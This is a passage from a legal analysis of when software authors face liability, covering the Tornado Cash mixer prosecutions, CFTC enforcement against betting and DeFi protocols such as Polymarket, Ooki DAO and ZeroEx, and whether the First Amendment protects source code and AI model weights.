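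*Taamneh* carries over better because the Supreme Court took its definition of aiding from criminal law. One of its sources was *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), which helps both sides. The Court held there that a person who actively takes part in a crime with full advance knowledge of it has the necessary intent, whatever he might have preferred. It left open the case of a gun shop owner who sells to a criminal, knowing but not caring what the buyer will do. Prosecutors see Storm as an active participant, while his lawyers say he is at most like the gun shop owner.

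But Storm is charged with conspiracy, and the closest precedents are two old cases about suppliers. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court held that merchants who sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers had not joined a conspiracy merely because they knew what the buyers were making. This is presumably why Storm's lawyer compared him to a sugar merchant.

In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court reached the opposite result. A drug company had sold a country doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed and gave discounts for large orders. Officials had warned the company that people were using its business to supply addicts. The Court upheld the company's conviction because it had encouraged the doctor's trade for profit, beyond merely knowing about it. The Court also considered intent easier to infer from sales of a restricted drug than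 from sales of sugar. A mixer is more like sugar in this respect, since Americans may lawfully use one.

Storm's lawyers are right that failing to prevent a crime is different from agreeing to assist it, and *Grokster*, *Taamneh* and *Cox* all support that distinction. But, as Failla pointed out at the hearing, prosecutors also rely on things Storm did.

That evidence still has to connect Storm to the criminals' purpose. Continuing to run the website after the Ronin theft helped the thieves only to the extent that they used it or that it attracted other users whose deposits hid theirs. Storm would have run it in much the same way if no thief had ever used the mixer. Prosecutors said the founders advertised untraceable transactions, but that would appeal to a donor in a dangerous country as well as to a hacker. The advertising in *Grokster*, by contrast, went to people already known for infringing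 copyright.

The evidence of profit has a similar weakness. Storm's TORN tokens could gain value no matter who used the mixer, so he had a reason to welcome all users. In *Grokster*, the Supreme Court warned that income that grows with use would not by itself prove unlawful intent. If prosecutors could show that Storm expected stolen money to raise the token's price, and promoted the mixer for that reason, his position would be much closer to the drug company's.

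Storm plainly agreed with the other founders to build and run Tornado Cash, so prosecutors do not need to show that he made a deal with the hackers. The dispute is about what the founders' agreement covered. To prove a conspiracy to launder money, prosecutors must show that the founders agreed to help hide criminal money, and the founders' knowledge that thieves were among their customers is not enough by itself to prove that.

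Knowledge matters much more on the section 1960 count. If Tornado Cash was a money transmitting business, an agreement to keep running it while knowingly moving stolen ether may be enough for a conviction, even if the founders wanted the thieves to stop using it. That may be why this was the only count on which the jury agreed.

Defendants can fairly object that a person should not go to prison for knowing indifference when the same indifference is not enough to make a company liable for damages. This is a good reason to interpret conspiracy narrowly. The objection is weaker against section 1960, because Congress chose to punish people who knowingly move criminal money, whether or not they want the crime to succeed.

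### Conduct that leads to liability

Suppliers are most likely to be held liable when they market to wrongdoers. In *Kalem v. Harper Brothers* (1911), which Thomas cited, a film company lost because it had advertised an unauthorised film of the novel *Ben-Hur* for public showing. The founders of Samourai Wallet went further and invited people they knew were thieves to use their mixer. Advertising a lawful feature, such as privacy, is much safer in the United States, but it did not protect Pertsev in the Netherlands. His team had launched Tornado Cash with a promise of complete anonymity.

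Tailoring a tool to wrongdoing can also lead to liability, but American and Dutch judges set very different thresholds. Under *Cox*, one substantial lawful use defeats the claim that a product is tailored to infringement, so hardly any general-purpose software will meet the American threshold. The Dutch judges asked whether the design was attractive to criminals. They noted that the 100-ether pool let people move large sums in few transactions, and that most of the stolen ether in the case went into it. They concluded that Tornado Cash "suits criminal use", in the words of the District Court of Oost-Brabant's English summary. The same pool would suit a wealthy person who wanted privacy, and the judges did not explain how a developer could serve such people without also serving criminals.

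Income is harder to interpret, because almost every supplier earns something from customers who break the law. Sony sold recorders to people who copied films illegally, and gun makers sold guns that ended up with cartels. In the *Cox* litigation, the appeals court had already rejected a separate claim because the company gained no direct financial benefit from piracy. Its subscribers paid for internet access whether or not they infringed. The file-sharing companies in *Grokster*, by contrast, would have lost most of their users without infringement, because it was the main attraction of their software. A developer who charges everyone the same fee and could stay in business without lawbreaking customers is therefore much safer than one whose business depends on them.

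## How have gambling and derivatives regulators treated authors of betting software?

Gambling and derivatives regulators have mostly pursued people who ran a betting or trading service. No author is known to have paid a penalty solely for publishing code. New York prosecutors tried a programmer who had licensed software to foreign bookmakers, but the jury could not agree on a verdict. The fines have gone to companies that also ran a website, to founders who controlled such a company, and to an organisation of voters that took over from one such company.

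Betting cases test authors' liability differently from laundering cases because offering an unlicensed bet is itself the offence. A laundering case requires an earlier crime, such as a theft or drug sale, that produced the money. A bookmaker without a licence breaks the law by taking a bet, even if the customer is honest and the bookmaker pays every winner. Regulators therefore don't have to show that anyone knew about an earlier crime, and the dispute is over whether the programmer, the website's owner or the stranger who took the other side offered the bet.

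U.S. states license gambling, while the federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates derivatives. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on a price or an event. A contract that pays $1 if a certain candidate wins an election looks like a bet and can also be a derivative. With few exceptions, companies may offer derivatives to the general public only on an exchange registered with the CFTC.

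### Robert Stuart's sportsbook software

Robert Stuart and his family owned Extension Software, which licensed a betting program called Action Sportsbook International to businesses in countries where sports gambling was legal. Perkins Coie's *Software Developer Accused of Aiding and Abetting Illegal Gambling* (2013) describes the program as infrastructure for online casinos and sportsbooks. Investigators confronted Stuart and his wife Susanne at their Arizona home in February 2011. In October 2012 Manhattan prosecutors charged the couple, their relative Patrick Read and the company.

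The charge was promoting gambling. New York punishes anyone who knowingly advances or profits from large-scale illegal bookmaking. It defines advancing gambling as conduct that "materially aids" it, including work on the equipment, so a supplier can be guilty without taking a bet.

According to a HuffPost column, members of the New York mob allegedly used a website built on the software to place bets from the United States. The columnist supposed that prosecutors would call this predictable, since an online Costa Rican bookmaker was unlikely to have only Costa Rican customers. The defence compared the company to someone who sells a deck of cards in Las Vegas, where poker is legal, and is then blamed for a game played elsewhere.

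The comparison understates the company's connection to its customers, because the company licensed the program to particular businesses rather than to strangers. But those businesses could lawfully use it where they operated, so the case should have depended on whether Stuart knew they were taking bets from New York.

The trial ended with a hung jury, nine to three in favour of acquittal. Prosecutors planned a second trial for September 2016, but it is unclear whether it took place. The defendants had turned down a plea bargain under which only one of them would face a charge and nobody would go to jail, but they would have to build a back door into the program so that prosecutors could see information about its users. The columnist wondered whether prosecutors had brought the case to get that access. This is speculation, but the offer does show that prosecutors saw a use for an author who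 could still change his product. An author could not have added a back door to an immutable contract.

### Polymarket

Polymarket, a New York company, offered bets on questions such as whether Donald Trump would win the 2020 election. Each market had a "yes" contract and a "no" contract, whose prices always added up to $1. Someone who bought "yes" at 75 cents received $1 if the event happened and nothing if it didn't. Trades ran through smart contracts.

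Polymarket's use of smart contracts did not change the result when the CFTC brought a case against it. The settlement order of January 2022, *In the Matter of Blockratize, Inc. d/b/a Polymarket.com*, focused on what the company's staff did. Staff wrote the questions, set the conditions for winning, and settled disputes through a committee made up entirely of employees. Nearly all trading went through the company's website. Even experts who used the blockchain directly needed the site, because it was the only place to find out which question a contract referred to. Polymarket could hardly have argued that its front end was not essential, as Storm's lawyers did about Tornado Cash.

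The CFTC's case against Polymarket targeted the company and its front end for running more than 900 markets without registering, a violation regardless of profit. Polymarket said it had made no profit from more than $130 million of trading. It charged 2 percent on each trade, but the fee went to the people who supplied the money that others traded against, who sometimes included Polymarket and its employees. The CFTC (2022) announced that Polymarket had agreed to pay $1.4 million and wind down the markets that broke the rules.

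### Ooki DAO and the token holders who voted

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner founded bZeroX, whose bZx protocol let people borrow to enlarge their bets on cryptocurrency prices. A trader who expected ether to rise against DAI, a token worth about a dollar, put up collateral. A smart contract then borrowed DAI from a pool that other users had funded, exchanged it for ether and locked the ether away. With a fivefold position, the trader gained or lost five times the movement in the price. Federal law treats leveraged trades like this as futures when ordinary customers make them, unless the buyer actually receives the commodity within 28 days.

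The founders of bZeroX both wrote and operated the software. According to the CFTC's *In the Matter of bZeroX, LLC; Tom Bean; and Kyle Kistner*, they ran a website that advertised "no need for any verification" of customers, and their company collected about $550,000 in fees. Bean and Kistner also held administrator keys that let them rewrite the contracts, halt trading and move the funds inside, although the company claimed on its site that it never took custody of users' assets. They used the keys several times to freeze trading and withdrawals after reported thefts.

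In August 2021 they transferred the keys to a DAO, in which holders of the protocol's token voted. Kistner told users that when regulators asked the founders to comply, the founders would be unable to do anything, because "we've given it all to the community". The CFTC said that the voters now ran the same business in the same way. In September 2022 the company and its founders agreed to pay a total of $250,000, and the founders agreed to take no further part in the DAO, by then called Ooki DAO.

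For the period after the transfer, the CFTC held Bean and Kistner liable because they had voted in the DAO. It classed the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group of people who pursue a common purpose without a charter. Under state partnership law, each member of a for-profit association of this kind is personally liable for its debts. In the CFTC's view, anyone who had voted their tokens to affect a proposal's outcome was a member.

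Under this rule, a person with a handful of tokens who voted to introduce identity checks could owe the entire fine, while someone who held a tenth of the tokens and never voted might owe nothing. This discourages the people most likely to make a protocol comply with the law. In a dissent published by the CFTC, Commissioner Summer Mersinger objected that her colleagues had no legal authority to base liability on votes. She thought they should have charged the founders with aiding and abetting, which depends on what each person did to help.

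On the day of the settlement, the CFTC (2022) also sued the DAO. The CFTC's lawyers delivered the court papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. Judge William Orrick, in California, ruled that the CFTC could sue a DAO, a decision the law firm Baker McKenzie treats as part of the background to later cases. Nobody appeared for the DAO, so in June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment, with a penalty of $643,542 and an order to close the website. He did not have to decide whether an ordinary voter was liable for any of the penalty.

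The CFTC's reasoning depends on somebody still being in control, as when bZeroX's founders gave their keys to other people. Tornado Cash's developers left nobody in control of the pools. The reasoning would be much harder to apply to an immutable pool like that, though voters who control a website or a changeable contract could still face liability.

### Opyn, Deridex and ZeroEx

In September 2023 the CFTC (2023) settled with three more companies. Opyn had created a token that followed the square of ether's price, so if ether doubled, the index behind the token quadrupled. Deridex offered leveraged contracts with no expiry date on the relative value of two cryptocurrencies. Each company had written and deployed a protocol and ran a website where people could trade on it. Opyn paid $250,000 and Deridex $100,000.

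Opyn tried to keep Americans out by blocking US internet addresses. The CFTC considered this insufficient because Americans could still get in, and it fined Opyn more than Deridex, which had done nothing to exclude them. The two cases differed in other ways, so the fines do not show that blocking addresses was useless. But a developer who relies on address blocking alone has little protection.

The ZeroEx order is more troubling for authors. ZeroEx had deployed a general trading protocol and ran a website called Matcha, where people could exchange thousands of pairs of tokens. Four of these tokens gave about double exposure to bitcoin or ether. If ether rose by 10 percent, someone holding an ether version gained roughly 20 percent. An unrelated firm had created the four tokens, and that firm's smart contracts did the borrowing that produced the leverage. People traded about $117 million of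 them on Matcha. ZeroEx charged no trading fee on those trades, but it still had to pay $200,000.

The CFTC's *In the Matter of ZeroEx, Inc* explains in a footnote why the agency treated ZeroEx as offering leverage. It reasons that anyone who "facilitates" the use of leverage counts as offering it, and that ZeroEx did so by deploying the protocol and operating Matcha. It does not say whether either alone would have been enough.

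Croke Fairchild's *What does it mean to “facilitate” leveraged trading* (2024) contrasts ZeroEx, which had not designed its software for leverage, with the exchanges Kraken and Bitfinex, which plainly offered customers leveraged trading. Lawyers quoted the same footnote against the CFTC. Blockworks' *CFTC commissioner, industry question legality of DeFi orders* reports the objection, shared by some inside the agency, that people on Matcha were making spot trades. These are ordinary purchases that settle at once, and the CFTC has no general power to regulate them.

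The critics have the better argument. A buyer on Matcha swapped one token for another, and ZeroEx lent her nothing. If helping people buy a leveraged token counts as offering leverage, "facilitate" could also cover a wallet maker or the developer of a token search tool. In practice the CFTC did not go nearly that far. ZeroEx promptly removed the tokens from Matcha, and the commissioners credited this as a remedy without requiring any change to the protocol. A year later they applied the same theory to Uniswap Labs, which ran the most popular website for trading on Uniswap, and the company paid $175,000.

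### Augur and the foreseeability test

Augur, a betting protocol launched on Ethereum in July 2018, comes closest to a case in which developers only published software. Its users wrote their own questions and bet against each other, and holders of a token called REP reported who had won. The Forecast Foundation developed the software and gave it away. The developers could halt the contracts in an emergency at launch, but they gave up that power within weeks. Coin Center's *Writing and publishing code alone cannot be a crime* quotes the foundation's warning that users must make sure their bets are legal.

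Polymarket's staff did most of the jobs that Augur left to its users. They chose the questions, ran the site and decided the results. Both products let Americans bet on elections without a registered exchange, so the CFTC could object to either. But to act against Augur, it would have had to pursue the programmers for the code they had written, or thousands of users one at a time.

Three months after Augur's launch, CFTC Commissioner Brian Quintenz considered the first option in a Dubai speech, *Remarks of Commissioner Brian D. Quintenz* (2018). He described a protocol very like Augur and asked who should answer for it. He excused the developers of the underlying blockchain, who might not know the betting contracts existed, and the miners, who process transactions but cannot judge whether each one is legal. That left the bettors and the people who wrote the betting contracts.

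Quintenz's test for the authors was whether they could "reasonably foresee, at the time they created the code", that Americans would probably use it to break CFTC rules. In his example, the authors had designed the code for exactly the activity the CFTC regulates and made no effort to keep Americans from using it. He thought there was a strong case that they had aided and abetted the violations. He compared them to someone who lends his car to a friend planning a bank robbery, but said it would be unreasonable to prosecute the car's manufacturer.

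Coin Center accepted the comparison but thought that most smart contract authors were in the manufacturer's position. It pointed out that almost any tool has foreseeable criminal uses. For example, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, a trade body, publishes a standard contract for derivatives. The association surely knows that two people can fill in the blanks to make an illegal swap, yet nobody blames it for that.

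That example is a good argument against a test of foreseeability alone, but a weaker defence of Augur. Quintenz asked whether illegal use was likely, not just possible. Professional traders use the standard contract for lawful deals every day, while an Augur bet between two members of the American public would probably have been illegal from the start. The best argument for Augur would have been that its users could live anywhere, including Britain, where betting on events is a permitted form of gambling, as Quintenz noted.

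A more basic problem is that his test falls well short of what the Commodity Exchange Act requires. The Act, which the CFTC enforces, punishes people who "willfully" aid a violation, and foreseeability is a test for negligence. The man who lends his car for a robbery, by contrast, knows the plan.

Four months later, Quintenz (2019) largely conceded the point in *Commissioner Brian D. Quintenz Responds to Coin Center’s Thinking on Publishing Code*. He wrote that the CFTC should not bring a case over publication alone unless it can prove that the developers intended the code to facilitate illegal conduct. As evidence of intent, he would look at whether they had modified the code in ways that enhanced the illegal activity, promoted that activity, or had a financial stake in it. He would also consider how narrowly they had designed the code. A program that can only distort the closing price of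 a futures contract suggests a guilty purpose, unlike a general trading tool.

These factors resemble the evidence that matters in the civil cases on misuse, and they would help an author who publishes software and then has no further involvement with it. They would help less if he earns fees from a betting protocol and keeps improving it, because he then meets two of them just by running a business. Quintenz said that none of the factors was decisive. He was speaking for himself both times, and the CFTC never adopted either version as a rule.

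Proving intent can be difficult even when the author knows his customer. Jitesh Thakkar, a programmer in Illinois, built custom software for Navinder Sarao, a London trader who used it to mislead others about demand by placing futures orders he meant to cancel. Federal prosecutors tried Thakkar in April 2019. The judge acquitted him of conspiracy, the jury deadlocked on the charges of aiding Sarao, and prosecutors dropped the case. Augur's developers did not know who their users were, so a case against them would have been harder still. No regulator is known to have brought one, perhaps partly because few people used Augur.

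### State injunctions and foreign blocks

Polymarket stopped serving Americans after its settlement and later returned through QCEX, an exchange already registered with the CFTC, which it bought for $112 million in July 2025. Registration brings duties that only an operator can perform, such as watching for manipulation, limiting position sizes and keeping records. An author who has published an immutable betting contract cannot perform these duties, so getting a licence would not solve the author's problem.

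Registration did not end the companies' disputes with regulators. Kalshi, a registered exchange in New York, began offering contracts on sports results in January 2025. State gambling regulators ordered it to stop, arguing that this was sports betting and required a state licence. Kalshi replied that Congress gave the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over derivatives on registered exchanges, which would displace state gambling law.

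Kalshi won the first rulings. In April 2025 federal judges in Nevada and New Jersey barred those states from acting against it. In August a judge in Maryland refused to do the same, because he was not persuaded that Congress had meant to displace the states' long-standing power over gambling. The Nevada judge lifted the order against that state in November.

Kalshi and the states disagree partly over the definition of a swap, the type of derivative involved. The definition covers payments that depend on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Kalshi points out that a football result affects sponsors, broadcasters and local businesses. The states answer that this reading would make every bet a swap, and that Congress is unlikely to have legalised sports betting nationwide without mentioning it. Their second point is stronger, because when Congress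 wrote the definition in 2010, another federal law prohibited most states from authorising sports betting.

State courts have also issued orders. In January 2026 a Massachusetts judge ruled that Kalshi could not offer sports contracts there without a state licence, and a Nevada judge temporarily barred Polymarket from offering its contracts to people in that state. The following month the CFTC sided with the exchanges in a brief asserting exclusive jurisdiction. These orders targeted companies' services within a state, not protocol authors. A win for Kalshi would probably not help protocol authors, because the exclusive jurisdiction Kalshi relies on covers registered exchanges.

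Foreign regulators have mainly restricted access to the front end. Switzerland's gambling authority added Polymarket to its list of blocked websites in November 2024, and Singapore ordered internet providers to block the site soon afterwards. In France, Polymarket stopped residents from betting after the national regulator began looking into the company. Blocking the site leaves the smart contracts running, and determined gamblers can get round the block with a VPN. But it deters casual users, and regulators can impose it without deciding whether anybody committed an offence by writing the software.

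### Whom regulators have reached

| Case | What the defendant did | Result | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stuart and Extension Software** | Licensed betting software to foreign businesses | Hung jury | Authors, as commercial suppliers |
| **Polymarket (2022)** | Wrote the bets, ran the website, decided the results | $1.4 million | Company and front end |
| **bZeroX and founders (2022)** | Held the keys, ran the website, later voted in the DAO | $250,000 | Company and founders |
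| **Ooki DAO (2023)** | Held the keys and governed by vote | $643,542 and closure of the website | Voters' organisation and front end |
| **Opyn (2023)** | Deployed a protocol and ran its website | $250,000 | Company, for protocol and front end |
| **Deridex (2023)** | Deployed a protocol and ran its website | $100,000 | Company, for protocol and front end |
| **ZeroEx (2023)** | Deployed a general protocol and ran Matcha | $200,000 | Company, mainly for the front end |
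| **Augur** | Published a protocol and ran little of it | No known action | None |

Every defendant that paid could still change a website, a set of keys or a list of tokens. The cases emphasized running a service, except for Stuart's, which came closest to punishing people for supplying software. Even he was accused of more than publishing it, since he had paying customers and knew what their business was.

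The record protects authors less than it appears to. Apart from Ooki DAO, which never defended itself, every defendant that paid settled without admitting or denying the CFTC's findings. A fine of $100,000 or $200,000 is usually cheaper than a lawsuit, so no judge has had to rule on the broad theory in the ZeroEx order. Regulators may have left authors like Augur's alone because scattered volunteers are much harder to fine than companies with an office and a bank account, not because they thought the law protected them.

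## Does free-speech law protect the release of code and model weights?

Free-speech law gives limited protection to people who publish code, and no US court appears to have ruled on model weights. Several appeals courts have accepted that code can be speech under the First Amendment. But the government can restrict code because of what it does when a computer runs it, as long as the restriction passes a fairly lenient test. In February 2026 one appeals court went further and held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code.

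### Encryption code

In the 1990s the US government controlled encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to share it with other researchers. The State Department told him he needed an export licence. The Commerce Department later adopted rules under which posting such code online could count as exporting it.

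Bernstein sued, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher's opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) relied on evidence that cryptographers use source code, the human-readable text of a program, to state their methods precisely enough for colleagues to test. Snuffle's source code filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything as submitted, because Bernstein had left out the hash function. He also had a political purpose. The government restricted encryption but not hash functions, and he wanted to show how easily a programmer could turn a hash function into encryption.

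Government lawyers replied that they cared only about what the code did. Fletcher answered that a little functionality could not remove expression's protection. She also objected to the licensing system as a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they publish. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, or delay indefinitely by referring an application to the president, and rejected applicants could not go to court. She limited her ruling to expressive software, and wrote that much software "surely is not" expressive. In dissent, Judge Thomas Nelson argued that most people who obtain encryption code want to use it to encrypt messages rather than read it.

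The *Bernstein* opinion has no legal force, though programmers often cite it as proof that code is speech. Chief Judge Hug withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the appeal (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government relaxed its rules a few months later, and the larger panel never decided the case. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2003.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, obtained a more lasting ruling. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The government let him export a printed book chapter containing code, but said he might need a licence for an electronic copy. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Chief Judge Boyce Martin held for the Sixth Circuit that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. He compared code to a musical score, which most people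 cannot read either. He also wrote that judges should consider what code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. Martin sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful, because the rules had changed.

### DVDs and intermediate scrutiny

The Second Circuit did that weighing in *Universal City Studios Inc. v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley published a magazine for hackers and had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks encrypted DVDs. Federal copyright law forbids distributing such tools. Film studios sued, and Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered Corley not to post DeCSS or knowingly link to it in order to spread it.

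The appeals judges accepted that DeCSS was partly speech. They included even object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, because experienced programmers can read it. A novel written in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English. But they rejected Corley's comparison of code to a recipe, because a cook has to read and understand a recipe to use it, while anyone can run a program with one click without understanding it.

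Judges next choose a level of scrutiny, and that choice decides most disputes of this kind. When a government restricts speech because of its content, judges apply strict scrutiny, and the restriction survives only if it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. When the government's reason has nothing to do with the content, judges apply intermediate scrutiny, which is much easier to pass. The *Corley* judges chose intermediate scrutiny because the studios objected to the program's ability to unlock DVDs, not to anything a reader might learn from it. They compared the order to a ban on skeleton keys, which would be treated the same way even if some of the keys had slogans on them.

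To pass intermediate scrutiny, a restriction must serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The judges had no doubt that preventing unauthorised access to films was a substantial interest. That interest was unrelated to suppressing expression, because the order would have applied to DeCSS even if no human could read the code. The burden on speech was harder to assess, since Corley could no longer post DeCSS to show other programmers how it worked. But he had not suggested a less restrictive way to prevent its instant worldwide distribution. The government could have punished only the people who used DeCSS unlawfully, but intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive method, so the court upheld the order.

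This was a generous application of the test. Kaplan had acknowledged that DeCSS was already widely available, so removing it from Corley's site could do little to stop people getting it. He hoped the order would at least deter others. In Junger's case, Martin had described a more demanding version of the test, which required the government to show that the harm is real and that its rule will reduce it "in a direct and material way". A judge who applied that requirement strictly might have questioned whether the order against Corley would reduce the harm.

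Kaplan was more cautious about links, because people might stop linking if they could be liable for whatever was on the linked page. He required clear and convincing evidence that the defendants knew DeCSS was on the page, knew that nobody could lawfully offer it, and linked to the page in order to spread it. The appeals court upheld the ban on linking without deciding whether the First Amendment requires such a strict standard.

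### Printable guns

Defense Distributed, a company in Texas, publishes files for 3D-printing guns. In 2013 the State Department, citing the arms-export rules it had once applied to Bernstein, told the company to take down its files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. The company sued. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to let it repost the files while the case continued, and in 2018 the federal government settled and agreed to allow publication.

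As *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts, New Jersey's attorney general then told the company to stop, and the legislature made it a crime to give code for printing a gun to unlicensed people in the state. The company took the files off its website in July 2018 and challenged the state's actions in court. In 2020 it put the files back online but screened out unlicensed people in New Jersey.

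Defense Distributed lost on 12 February 2026 in the Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Cheryl Krause (2026) held that code with no expressive purpose, use or intent falls outside the First Amendment. Judges in those states therefore apply intermediate scrutiny only if the person claiming protection first shows that the code, as used, communicates ideas. They must consider what sort of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it conveys, if anything.

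Krause rejected the comparison with a musical score, reasoning that people always express something when they compose or play music, but a program can carry out a task without expressing anything. She also borrowed an argument from the law professor Orin Kerr, who observed in 2000 that robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach bank robbery, yet nobody has a right to do it. But someone who posts code has not robbed anything and is more like the author of a manual on bank robbery, which weakens the analogy. The best answer to this objection, from *Corley*, is that a manual, unlike a program, cannot carry out the act for its reader.

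The decision leaves open whether gun files are speech. The company's complaint listed file formats and described some of the contents only as "files concerning" the Liberator or other weapons. It did not explain which files could program a printer or what a reader could learn from them. The trial judge invited the company to add these details, but it declined. Another publisher with a fuller complaint might win. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling even improved technology companies' chances, because it confirmed that the First Amendment can cover code.

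The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". They argued that the appeals courts disagree, which is true for source code. The Sixth Circuit protects it because programmers can communicate through it, while the Third Circuit asks whether the person claiming protection actually does. In September, the justices told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). That suggests some interest in the case but does not mean they will hear it.

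### Free speech in the mixer cases

EFF made the broadest free-speech argument about Tornado Cash in a brief supporting the users who sued over the sanctions. It argued that the sanctions restricted code because of its content, so they had to survive strict scrutiny. The argument is doubtful if judges follow *Corley*, because OFAC objected to what the mixer did for thieves, not to anything people might learn by reading the code.

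EFF had a better argument about how much speech the listing burdened. It pointed out that OFAC could have blocked transactions without affecting the copy of the code on GitHub, and that OFAC's later guidance on copying and teaching the code showed it could separate the two. That argument could succeed even under intermediate scrutiny. The Treasury could reply that GitHub chose to remove the code, but companies are predictably cautious when vague rules carry criminal penalties.

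Judge Pitman rejected the users' own free-speech claim before they won their appeal on the meaning of "property". He reasoned that they could still study and teach the code, and that donors have no constitutional right to the payment service of their choice.

Storm argued that prosecutors were punishing him for publishing code. Judge Failla rejected this argument in September 2024, when she refused to dismiss the charges. As a trial judge in New York, she has to follow *Corley*, which does not treat a program's ability to perform a task as speech. After the trial, she did not address the subject at the hearing on Storm's motion for acquittal.

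He also relied on an exemption in IEEPA, the main sanctions statute. Congress added it in 1988 and widened it in 1994 to stop presidents from using sanctions to block the exchange of ideas. It bars a president from regulating, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. The statute's examples include publications, films, CD-ROMs and artworks, but not software. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok, because people use the app to share videos and other informational materials.

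The exemption probably covers the text of Tornado Cash's source code, which anyone can read like a technical manual. It is much less likely to cover a withdrawal, because the thief receives ether, not information. OFAC also reads the exemption narrowly. Its regulations exclude works that did not exist when the parties made their deal, and help with altering or marketing existing works. Judge Failla let the sanctions charge go to trial.

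### Publishing, running a service and conspiring

Of the things a software developer does, publishing code has the best claim to free-speech protection. Someone who posts a mixer's source code is showing other programmers how it works, even if many visitors only want to run it. A developer who also pays for a website, recruits relayers and collects fees is running a business, and the government can regulate that business regardless of who wrote the code.

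The Second Circuit drew a similar distinction in *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000). The defendants sold a program that signaled when to buy and sell currency futures, and urged customers to follow the signals without second-guessing them. The judges held that the government could make the sellers register as trading advisers, because customers who obeyed the signals mechanically were not receiving ideas to think about. They accepted that the same signals might be speech to a customer who treated them as advice.

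The Supreme Court held in *Giboney v. Empire Storage* (1949) that the First Amendment does not protect words that are an integral part of a crime. People who conspire by talking to each other can therefore be prosecuted, and the founders of Samourai Wallet could not have defended their invitation to hackers as an opinion about privacy.

Instructions are harder to classify. The *Corley* judges cited cases in which courts refused to protect instructions for building explosives or evading tax, and another in which a court protected a magazine article describing a dangerous sexual practice. Intent can make the difference. In 1997 the Fourth Circuit let the relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it meant to help murderers.

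Storm's prosecutors called every step he took to further the service criminal, which failed to clearly separate publishing code from running a business. Taken literally, their claim would cover publishing an improvement to the code, and the verdict did not show which of his acts the jurors relied on. Under *Stromberg v. California* (1931), a conviction cannot stand if the jury was free to base it on protected speech alone and may have done so. To use that rule, Storm would have to show that his improvements were protected and that Failla's instructions allowed jurors to convict him for publishing them.

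### The case for protecting model weights

An AI model with 8 billion weights is a file of 8 billion numbers, typically about 16 gigabytes in size. An automated training process sets those numbers, and nobody can predict the model's output by reading them.

Developers usually release other things alongside the weights. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, describes an AI system as a stack of components, including source code, training data, weights and system prompts (standing instructions to the model), each of which can be more or less open. The distinction between components matters for free speech because a government could restrict the weights without restricting the rest of the release. A paper that explains how a company trained its model is plainly speech, and the program that runs the model is ordinary source code.

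Supporters of protection can point out that scientists study weights, for example to find out which parts of a model respond to a particular idea, and need the actual numbers to check one another's findings. Fletcher protected Bernstein's code for much the same reason. The numbers look meaningless, but that isn't decisive, because the *Corley* judges thought it irrelevant how easily people can understand a work.

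Supporters can also cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court wrote that creating and disseminating information is speech. Defense Distributed relied on that sentence too. Krause replied that the sentence was a passing remark and that the justices struck down the law at issue because it discriminated against certain speakers' messages.

Another argument is that people have a right to receive the weights. The Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive information since *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a law that made people ask the post office for foreign communist propaganda before it would deliver it. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that the law should protect what AI programs produce, mainly because users have rights to listen and to speak. This reasoning also extends naturally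 to weights, because people who cannot obtain a model cannot use it to write or learn.

This argument is the most promising because it doesn't depend on anyone reading the weights. The Supreme Court has protected the materials used to produce speech, striking down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink in 1983. But that tax singled out the press. A rule against releasing models that can help design a virus would apply whether people used them to write novels or to run laboratories, so a judge would probably see it as a rule about what the models can do.

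### The case against

Law scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who co-wrote *Untangling AI Openness*, argued in *Lawfare* in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights. Source code is protected because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. Weights are much more like machinery, since almost everyone who downloads them wants to run the model. Kerr's warning against protecting everything that can teach somebody something also supports this conclusion.

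*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) also supports this argument. The Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher liable for a guide to wild mushrooms that had led two readers to poison themselves. The judges distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which they compared to a compass, because pilots use charts as tools. Krause relied on this distinction for code, and it fits weights even better, because a pilot can read a chart directly but a user can't learn anything from weights until a computer runs them.

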